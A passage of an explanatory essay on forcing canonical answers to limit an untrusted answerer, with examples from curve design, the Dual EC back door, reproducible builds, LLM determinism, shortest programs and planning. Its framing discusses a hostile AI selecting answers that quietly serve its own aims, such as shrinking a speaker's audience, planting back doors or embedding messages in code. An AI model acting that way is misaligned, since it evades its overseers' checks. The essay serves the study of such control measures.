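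A rule that anyone can check restrains a designer only if someone does check it. Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's published procedure and found that it doesn't produce most of Brainpool's published curves. A document from a few years later describes a slightly different procedure that does. They found no earlier mention of the discrepancy, so perhaps nobody had checked before.

### The smallest suitable number

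SafeCurves calls a method of generating curves rigid if it leaves few possible results. In a fully rigid method, the designer explains every step. One example is Curve25519, which Daniel Bernstein designed:

1. The prime is 2^255 − 19, because computers calculate quickly with primes very close to a power of 2.
2. The equation is y² = x³ + Ax² + x, again for speed.
3. (A − 2)/4 must be a small whole number, which speeds up one of the multiplications.
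4. Of the curve and its twist, one must have 4 times a prime number of points and the other 8 times a prime. Both primes must be above 2^252.
5. A is the smallest positive number that meets these conditions, which is 486662.

Anyone can check the last step by testing all 121,664 smaller candidates. One of the searches in *How to manipulate curve standards* took about four seconds per curve on a single processor core, and at that speed the whole check would take less than a week. A large conference has far too many earlier timetables to test. *Elliptic Curves for Security* (Langley, 2016), the internet standard for the curve, includes the procedure that leads to 486662.

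The conditions still involve some choice. Without the requirement that both primes exceed 2^252, A would be 358990. SafeCurves expects public research to settle which conditions are sensible. Bernstein and colleagues were less optimistic about rules that select the smallest suitable numbers. They counted 294,912 possible results by combining plausible arguments about security levels, primes, equations and the meaning of "smallest".

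They found that a designer has much less freedom when users insist on the fastest curve, because a rival can disprove a false claim of speed by running a test. Bernstein isn't a neutral judge, since his Curve25519 holds many of the speed records, but others can repeat the tests. The last column below gives the chance that a designer has at least one weak curve to choose from, if one curve in a million is weak.

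| What users accept | Possible curves | Bits | Chance of a weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any curve that passes the tests (224-bit prime) | about 2^209 | 209 | practically certain |
| A curve from an unexplained seed | as many as the designer can afford to test | depends on computing power | practically certain |
| A curve from a natural constant | about 2^20 | 20 | 65% |
| The curve with the smallest suitable numbers | 294,912 | 18.2 | 26% |
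| The fastest curve | fewer than 960 | under 10 | under 0.1% |

The researchers knew of no proposal that leaves only one curve.

Rigidity also doesn't protect against a weakness that most curves have. According to *How rigid is rigid enough?*, a post to an internet standards group, only about one in 50 curves of a common type and size has a secure twist. If designers had chosen a rigid rule before anyone knew about attacks on twists, it would probably have produced a curve with an insecure twist, even though nobody wanted one.

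### Two unexplained points

The best-known scandal over an unexplained constant concerned two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. They are part of Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it computes the point sQ, outputs most of the digits of one of that point's coordinates, and derives the next secret number from sP.

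P is always some multiple of Q, say P = dQ. Someone who knows d can reconstruct sQ from the output by trying values for the few missing digits, then multiply it by d. The result is sP, from which they can compute the next secret number and everything the generator outputs afterward. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden linked the NSA to the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year. *Standardization for the black hat* (Bernstein, 2016) lists work on it under the title "Dual EC: a standardized back door".

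No test of P and Q can show whether the person who picked them knows d, because a suitable d exists for every pair. Deriving Q from the hash of a public phrase would have helped, because the designers could have tried a billion phrases without learning d for any of them. Finding d is the same hard problem that protects the encryption. A designer can still cheat with hashed curves by testing each one for the secret weakness.

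In ordinary elliptic-curve encryption, the designer can choose from a very large number of starting points, but the choice gives them hardly any influence. SafeCurves explains that if one starting point on a curve made the secret numbers easy to find, an attacker could use it to find them for every other starting point too. The designer therefore gains nothing by choosing a particular one.

### One way to write an answer

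Often a chooser is free only in how it writes an answer, and requiring a normal form removes that freedom. Suppose the chooser has to describe all the solutions of x + y + z = 6 and x + 2y + 3z = 10. It could use these equations, or 2x + 3y + 4z = 16 and y + 2z = 4, or infinitely many other pairs with the same solutions.

Reduced row echelon form allows only one pair of equations. Each equation must start with a coefficient of 1, each must start further to the right than the one before, and the unknown that starts an equation can't appear in any other. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives y + 2z = 4, and subtracting the result from the first gives x − z = 2. The only permitted answer is therefore "x − z = 2, y + 2z = 4". A checker can do these subtractions itself, in about n³ steps for n equations in n unknowns.

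This settles how to describe the set of solutions, but an answerer that has to supply a single solution can still choose between (2, 4, 0), (3, 2, 1) and many others. The form also depends on the order of the unknowns, so someone has to fix the order first.

### Numbering a network

Networks are harder to put in normal form. In the earlier example of matching this year's talks to last year's, the talks that share listeners form the chain B–A–D–C. There are 24 ways to number the four talks from 1 to 4, and these produce 12 different lists of links. An answerer that may choose the numbering therefore has 3.6 bits of discretion, although every list describes the same chain.

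A canonical labelling numbers each network so that two networks get identical lists exactly when they are isomorphic. Programs such as nauty find one by alternating between two operations, refinement and branching:

1. **Refine.** Give all the talks the same colour, then separate those that have different numbers of links to some colour. B and C have one link each, while A and D have two, so the ends of the chain get one colour and the middle talks another. Further refinement changes nothing, because both ends have the same kinds of neighbours, and so do both middle talks.
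2. **Branch.** B and C still share a colour, so give B a colour of its own and refine again. A is linked to B and D isn't, so they separate too. Every talk now has its own colour, and B, C, A and D become 1, 2, 3 and 4. The links are 1–3, 2–4 and 3–4.
3. **Try the alternative.** Starting with C instead makes C, B, D and A the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The links are again 1–3, 2–4 and 3–4.
4. **Compare.** If the branches produce different lists, keep the one that ranks highest in a fixed order.

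Last year's chain, W–X–Y–Z, gives the same list, so the two conferences match.

The branches sometimes produce different lists. Suppose seven talks form a triangle and a separate ring of four. Every talk has two links, so refinement can't distinguish them, and a branch that starts in the triangle gives a different list from one that starts in the ring. The program needs to try only two starting points, one in each group, because the three talks in the triangle are interchangeable and so are the four in the ring. It can also drop a branch as soon as some fixed measure shows that the branch will lose the comparison.

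These shortcuts make the programs fast on most networks, but some specially constructed ones still take exponential time. According to *Graph Isomorphism and Beyond* (Neuen, 2026), László Babai proved the two best general guarantees. His 2016 isomorphism test takes n^((log n)²) steps for networks with n points, up to a constant factor in the exponent. In 2019 he showed how to compute a canonical form in quasi-polynomial time too, with some fixed power of log n in the exponent. As of June 2026, *Graph Isomorphism and Representation Theory* (Grochow and Urisman, 2026) still listed graph isomorphism among the few problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm or proof of NP-completeness.

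### Checking a canonical labelling

The interactive test described earlier can confirm that two networks aren't isomorphic, but it needs an answerer that responds to surprise questions.

Banković, Drecun and Marić (2023), in *A Proof System for Graph (Non)-Isomorphism Verification*, developed a written alternative. Their program returns a canonical form and a certificate, a series of small steps that a separate checker can confirm. For the four talks, the steps would show that refinement separates the ends from the middle, that the program had to branch on B and C, and that it could skip C because reversing the chain leaves the network unchanged. Two different canonical forms, each with a certificate, prove that two networks aren't isomorphic.

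The checker is much simpler than the search program, so it is easier to read or prove correct. The researchers also proved the main theorems behind the method in Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking system. But the certificate has to either follow each branch or give a reason to skip it, so it can become very long when the search is long. As with the earlier proofs, a program should discard the certificate after the check.

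The organiser also has to decide in advance which canonical form to use. Banković and colleagues describe a general scheme with adjustable rules for refining, branching and comparing. Any rules that meet certain conditions give a correct method, but different rules can give different canonical forms. The checker enforces the one set of rules the organiser chose.

A canonical form also leaves a choice between interchangeable talks, such as B and C in the chain. No rule based only on the network can distinguish them, so the organiser still needs another rule, such as the alphabetical order used earlier.

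### Identical programs from the same source

Most people who install a program receive a file that someone else compiled, meaning translated from source code into instructions for a processor. Even if the source is public, users can't easily tell whether the file came from it. Reproducible builds solve this by making the compiled file canonical, which means that the same source, tools and build instructions must always produce the same file, bit for bit. Several people can then build the program independently and compare short fingerprints of their files. If one builder has added something, that builder's fingerprint won't match the others.

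Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons:

| What differs | Cause | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | A tool writes the current time into the file | Use the date of the last change to the source |
| Order of contents | The disk lists files in no particular order | Sort them by name |
| Folder names | The compiler records where the source was stored | Substitute a fixed name |
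| Language and time zone | These affect sorting and the way dates look | Use the same settings everywhere |
| Random or parallel steps | Tools invent identifiers, or tasks finish in a different order | Fix the random numbers and sort the results |

Harmless differences between builds of the same software let a dishonest builder hide data or malicious changes. The order of 20 files alone can encode 61 bits. More importantly, when every build differs anyway, nobody can tell an added back door from a changed date without examining the file in detail. Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of software packages, began a systematic effort to remove such differences in 2013, and its tests now produce identical files for the large majority of packages.

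The builder can then choose only whether to deliver the file. Whoever writes the source still has nearly all of their freedom, because compilers discard comments and often variable names but carry out the instructions in the source. In early 2024, someone who had become a maintainer of the compression tool xz hid a back door in its released source files. A faithful build on the systems it targeted reproduced the back door exactly.

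The people who write the tools also keep some freedom. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture how a compiler could insert a back door into other programs and into new versions of itself, even after someone had removed every trace from its source. If all the builders use that compiler, their files will match but all be compromised. One defence is to compile the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. If neither compiler has a back door and the builds are reproducible, the final file will be identical to the one the original compiler produces from that source.

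Reproducible builds work when an untrusted AI only compiles or packages software. If the AI also writes the source, a reproducible build guarantees only that users get the program the AI wrote, including any choices that serve its own aims.

### Repeatable answers from a language model

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Users can often set a value called the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable token. The same question should then always produce the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't.

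For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

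Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it starts with 10^20, subtracts 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a much smaller rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may change too.

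But rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of addition changes between runs. The order changes because the number of requests that the server handles together varies, and the software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches. A reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed the thousands of calculations that a graphics processor does in parallel, which can finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that the calculations in question always give the same result for exactly the same input.

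The company rewrote the three affected kinds of calculation so that they always add numbers in the same order. For example, ordinary software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 when it has spare processors, and into fewer parts when it doesn't. The new version always uses parts of 256, with the remaining 232 terms at the end. After this change, all 1,000 replies were identical.

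Making the output repeatable slowed the system down. In a separate test, a smaller model on one graphics processor wrote 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds with the standard software. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The company had put little effort into speed, so better software could reduce the slowdown. Developers may accept some slowdown for their own reasons, such as more stable training. In one experiment, reinforcement learning collapsed partway through because the software that generated replies and the software that learned from them rounded differently. Training ran smoothly once their results matched exactly, although a standard statistical correction also worked.

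The method guarantees identical replies only with the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of graphics processors can also change replies significantly, even when the model always takes the most probable token. The problem is worst for models that reason at length, because a small early difference can lead to different reasoning and a different final answer. Anyone who wants to check a reply by rerunning the model therefore needs the same hardware and software as well as a copy of the model.

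Repeatable software lets people confirm that a reply really came from a given model and question, which limits the freedom of whoever runs the model. Without it, an operator who could pick any of the 80 replies about Feynman would have 6.3 bits of discretion, and could blame rounding if someone else got a different reply. Repeatable software makes a substituted reply easy to detect. This also works at higher temperatures if people fix the random numbers in advance and the operator doesn't choose them.

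### Why repeatable doesn't mean canonical

None of this limits the freedom of the model itself. Like the program in the first section that copies a secret bit, a model whose aim is to give C's speaker a small audience can be repeatable and return "A1 B2 C4" in all 1,000 runs. A canonical answer has to follow from a rule that doesn't depend on the answerer. "Whatever this model outputs" is a fixed rule, but the output depends on the model's training, which may have given it the aims people worry about.

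Reproducible builds rely on a similar rule, "whatever this compiler produces". The rule works better for compilers because people can read a compiler's source and compare the programs it produces with those from other compilers, which must at least behave the same way. Nobody can yet read a language model's aims from its billions of parameters. Comparing models is also less informative, because two honest models can easily return different valid timetables. If they return the same one, they may have learned the same preference from similar training data.

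Repeatability is still useful for investigating a model. The organiser can swap the names of B's and C's speakers, leave everything else unchanged and ask again. If the timetable changes, repeatable software lets the organiser attribute the difference to the names, whereas with ordinary software it might be the result of rounding. That doesn't prove that the model favours anyone, because even a harmless change of wording can change which of two equally good timetables the model picks. But if the same speaker ends up in slot 4 whichever talk they are giving, at one conference after another, the organiser has good reason to stop using the model.

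## What is lost when design and planning questions must have one answer?

A rule that leaves only one valid answer also excludes answers that people might have preferred. For example, the rule might accept only the valid answer that comes first in dictionary order, which has nothing to do with quality. Suppose six talks, A to F, go into four slots, and only A and B need different slots because they share listeners. The first valid timetable is "A1 B2 C1 D1 E1 F1", which puts five talks in slot 1 and leaves slots 3 and 4 empty. A visitor could hear at most two talks, but could hear four if the organiser used all four slots.

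The organiser could rank timetables by quality and use dictionary order only to break ties. But the checker would then have to confirm that no better timetable exists, which is usually impractical for several hundred talks.

### The shortest program that passes the tests

Christiano's procedure looks for the shortest valid answer before it applies dictionary order. For programs, this can give bad results. Suppose people want a program that decides whether a year y is a leap year, and they test it on every year from 1901 to 2099. In Python, the shortest expressions that pass all 199 tests have five characters. One is `y%4<1`, which divides y by 4 and checks whether the remainder is below 1. It gives the wrong answer for 2100, because a year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

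A competent programmer would have written the full rule, `y%4==0 and (y%100!=0 or y%400==0)`, but a demand for the shortest program excludes it because it has 33 characters. Adding 1900 and 2100 to the tests would not change that, because `y%4<1<y%1900%200` passes all 201 with 16 characters. That expression wrongly treats 2200 as a leap year, and few readers could tell what it is for.

Short programs can also be slow. A program that tries every possible timetable takes only a few lines and passes any test with three talks, but it would practically never finish with 300 talks and 40 slots.

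Short programs do have an advantage, though. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes the principle that a short rule that fits the data is unlikely to do badly on new cases. This is because there are few short rules. Only about 7.8 billion strings have five printable characters or fewer. A rule that is wrong in 10% of cases passes 300 random tests with a probability of about one in 50 trillion, so the chance that any rule this short and this bad passes is below 1 in 6,000.

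This argument holds only if the tests are drawn at random from the cases that matter, and even then they often miss rare faults. The leap-year check `y%4<1` is wrong in three years out of every 400, so it would pass 100 random tests 47% of the time.

### How long it takes to find the shortest program

With no limit on running time, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text is uncomputable, meaning no algorithm can find it for every text. A shorter candidate program may still be running after years, and no general method can determine whether it will ever stop.

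A time limit makes the problem computable but not easy. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) studies programs that must fit a set of examples. In the cases used for the proof, solving linear equations quickly finds some rule that fits, but deciding whether a short program fits is NP-hard under randomised reductions. It remains NP-hard even when either a short program is guaranteed to fit or every program up to a certain factor longer does barely better than guessing.

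Proving that a program is the shortest possible can take far longer than finding it. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) looked for the shortest programs that sort a few numbers using a small set of processor instructions. For four numbers, their fastest search found a program with 20 instructions in 2.4 seconds. Proving that 19 instructions aren't enough took two weeks, about 500,000 times as long.

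Requiring the shortest program still leaves many valid answers. At least 2.2 million programs tie at 20 instructions. For three numbers, 5,602 programs tie at 11 instructions, which gives an answerer 12.5 bits of discretion. In one benchmark, the fastest of these took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9, so a rule that picks one by dictionary order could nearly double the running time. Many of the 5,602 differ only in instruction order or register names, and a normal form would remove those differences.

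Whoever chooses the permitted instructions also influences which program is the shortest. A 2023 paper on AlphaDev, an AI system from Google DeepMind, stated that a program needs at least 17 instructions to sort three numbers, including six that move the numbers to and from memory. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gave two counterexamples. Ullrich and Hack explain that one uses a loop and the other uses more complex instructions, and they confirm the original claim for the smaller set of instructions.

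People sometimes find the best answer long before anyone can prove it is the best. A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. Donald Knuth's textbook lists one that sorts 11 numbers with 35 comparisons, but *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (Harder, 2020) gave the first proof that 34 are too few. Harder's program produced a certificate, which a formally verified checker confirmed. An untrusted answerer could supply such a certificate too, if it could do the search.

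Exhaustive search still takes a long time for larger programs. *EPSO* (2025) presents a superoptimiser for small programs that run inside an operating system. A superoptimiser searches for the best program equivalent to a given one. To save time, EPSO searches short fragments in advance, turns the results into replacement rules and applies these to whole programs. This improves the programs but doesn't prove that they are the shortest.

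### Moving blocks

Planning researchers have proved how much harder it is to find the shortest plan than a reasonably short one. The blocks world is a standard test problem in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a stack. Suppose P stands on Q and R stands on S, and the goal is to have P on S and R on Q. Neither P nor R can go straight to its place, because the other is in the way. The planner can reach the goal in three moves by putting P on the table, moving R onto Q, and then moving P onto S.

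Gupta and Nau (1992) call this situation a deadlock in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. When many deadlocks overlap, putting one block on the table can resolve several of them, and it is hard to work out which few blocks to move there. Gupta and Nau proved that this makes finding a shortest plan NP-hard.

Finding a plan is easy if it doesn't have to be the shortest. The planner can move every block to the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. With 10,000 blocks, all out of place, this takes at most 20,000 moves, while even the best plan needs at least 10,000. If some blocks are already in place, a slightly more careful method leaves them there. Gupta and Nau show that this method's plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest, and that its running time grows no faster than the cube of the problem's size.

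People who want a single plan can therefore fix a simple method, for example by always moving the alphabetically first block it allows. Anyone can run this method, so they don't need an untrusted answerer. The plan takes at most twice as many moves as necessary, and usually fewer than that. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux report programs that handle 10,000 blocks in a second and produce plans whose average length is well below twice the shortest. Finding a shortest plan takes much more computation, and there can still be more than one. In the example with four blocks, the planner can start with P or with R, and both plans take three moves.

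### Who writes the criteria?

People can add criteria that matter to them until only one answer is left, instead of using an arbitrary order. With the three talks and four slots, an organiser might want A before B, C after both, and the earliest possible finish. Only "A1 B2 C3" meets these criteria. Another organiser might want A before B, slot 3 free for lunch, and the longest talk last. If C is the longest, only "A1 B2 C4" is left, which puts C at the end of the afternoon.

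Both lists sound sensible, and whoever picks one decides where C goes. If an untrusted AI suggests the criteria, it regains the discretion they were meant to remove. It can also give a true and reasonable justification for each criterion, as a designer can for a natural-looking rule for an encryption curve.

People may well need an AI's help with the criteria for software. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that turning what users want into something a computer can check is the main challenge for reliable AI-written code. The options range from a few tests that rule out likely misunderstandings, through complete specifications, to special-purpose languages from which a tool generates correct code. The more complete options leave fewer programs to choose from but take more work to write.

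*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests how well AI agents write formal specifications. An agent reads a programming problem, writes a specification and revises it after running a verifier on sample cases. The evaluation then applies hidden tests to the specification. These tests can catch a wrong specification, but they are less useful for limiting the influence an agent has when it chooses among valid ones, because two specifications can both pass and still lead to different programs.

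The organiser can limit this influence by fixing the criteria before anyone submits a talk. An AI that helps write the criteria can still favour long talks or early slots, but it can't single out C's speaker unless it can predict what that speaker will submit.

### What style rules leave free

The commenter who suggested random style rules to Fischer wanted to keep back doors out of AI-written software. The rules could require one part of a program to declare each variable as late as possible and another to declare them all at the start. Fischer asked whether the aim was a canonical form that removes the AI's freedom. The commenter compared the rules to telling an architect that all columns must be Roman arches.

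A trusted formatter can easily enforce fixed rules of this kind. But the formatter can't decide which algorithm the program uses, which software it relies on, or which precautions it leaves out. In Gwern's example, a rule about where to declare variables doesn't affect whether the AI picks the database with default passwords.

An AI model can often be identified from the code it wrote, even after a partial clean-up. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) trained a classifier to tell which model had written a C program. With two candidates it was right 97.6% of the time, and removing the comments lowered accuracy by only two to three percentage points. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites an accuracy of 94.5% for C code from five models, where guessing would give 20%, and extends the method to JavaScript. Working programs can thus carry information about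 which model wrote them even when the model wasn't trying to include it, and a model deliberately sending a message could presumably include more.

### Ordinary answers can be unsafe

Removing an AI's choice among answers doesn't make the remaining answer safe. Christiano allowed for this when he considered that typical cancer cures might be deadly. In one version of Gwern's database example, an AI that isn't hostile leaves passwords out of its plan because they have nothing to do with curing cancer, and strangers copy the AI within hours.

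Fischer replied that a plan without hostile selection is a large gain, because people then have to defend themselves only against other people and accidents, not a superintelligence. They could prevent this leak by keeping the AI's computer off the internet and carrying out the plan on a different one. Gwern answered that people had once expected to be as careful with language models, and then connected them to the internet anyway. Fischer agreed that the method doesn't solve that problem.

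Suppose the organiser needs a registration website that stores visitors' payment details. Of the designs that work, 30% leave the database open to anyone, and one in a million contains a hidden back door that only the answerer could find. The organiser can run a trusted scan for known weaknesses, and only 1% of the designs that pass are open to ordinary hackers.

| How the design is chosen | Without the scan | With the scan |
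|---|---|---|
| A hostile answerer chooses freely | Back door, with certainty | Back door, with certainty |
| Random draw from the designs that pass | 30% risk of an open database | 1% risk from ordinary hackers |
| Shortest design that passes | Open database, almost certainly | No precaution that the scan doesn't require |

The first row supports Fischer, since scanning for known weaknesses doesn't help against an AI system that can choose an unknown one. The second supports Gwern, because a random draw alone leaves a risk that no business would accept. Only combining the random draw with the scan reduces both risks.

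The problem in the last row is worse than Gwern suggests. Security usually takes extra lines of code, so a rule that picks the shortest design favours designs that leave it out. Alphabetical order can do the same by accident. A rule that takes the first acceptable database in the alphabet will always pick MongoDB, which Gwern warns about, over PostgreSQL, even without a hostile AI. For design questions, a random draw is therefore often safer than a fixed order that ignores security.

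Another commenter described a danger that a scan might not cover either. A design might work exactly as promised and still harm people who don't know its hazards, as could happen if someone gave James Watt a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity. Users therefore also need to understand how a design works before they build it.

### Keeping some of the choice

People can fix the important part of an answer and leave the details free. For example, the organiser could fix the timetable by a rule and let the answerer assign the rooms. If three talks are in different slots and each can go in any of three rooms, the answerer would have 27 options, or 4.75 bits. This freedom is harmless if the rooms are alike. If one room is much smaller, the answerer can still cut C's audience by putting the talk there. The organiser has to know which details matter, and that can be difficult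 in a large program.

A short list gives people more say over quality. Suppose the organiser obtains ten website designs by setting ten separate random constraints, each strict enough to leave about one design. The best of ten random designs, by whatever measure the organiser prefers, is better on average than about 91% of all valid designs. If a reviewer can recognise an open database, the list fails only if all ten designs have one, which has a chance of about 1 in 170,000 when the answerer submits every design it can. The reviewer can't recognise the hidden back door, but the chance that any of the ten constraints allows it is at most about 1 in 100,000.

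The constraints are essential, because an answerer that writes the list freely can put the back door in all ten designs. Reading ten designs also takes ten times as long as reading one, unless people can compare them automatically. Ullrich and Hack did this by timing their sorting programs, including all 5,602 of the shortest programs for sorting three numbers and a sample of 4,000 for sorting four. The best program in the sample made a standard sorting method faster than any earlier program they tested did. An organiser could run such tests on an untrusted answerer's programs, provided the programs can't harm the computer that runs them.

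Where little is at stake, people can accept the answerer's discretion. If the worst valid menu for a staff lunch wastes $50, an answerer can't waste more than that, even with a million menus to choose from. The number of bits matters much less than the worst answer that the checker accepts. The organiser can limit the harm from the timetable in the same way, by rejecting any version that would shrink a speaker's audience by more than 10% compared with a normal slot. The answerer could still take 10% from the same speaker at every conference, but it could no longer leave C with half an audience.
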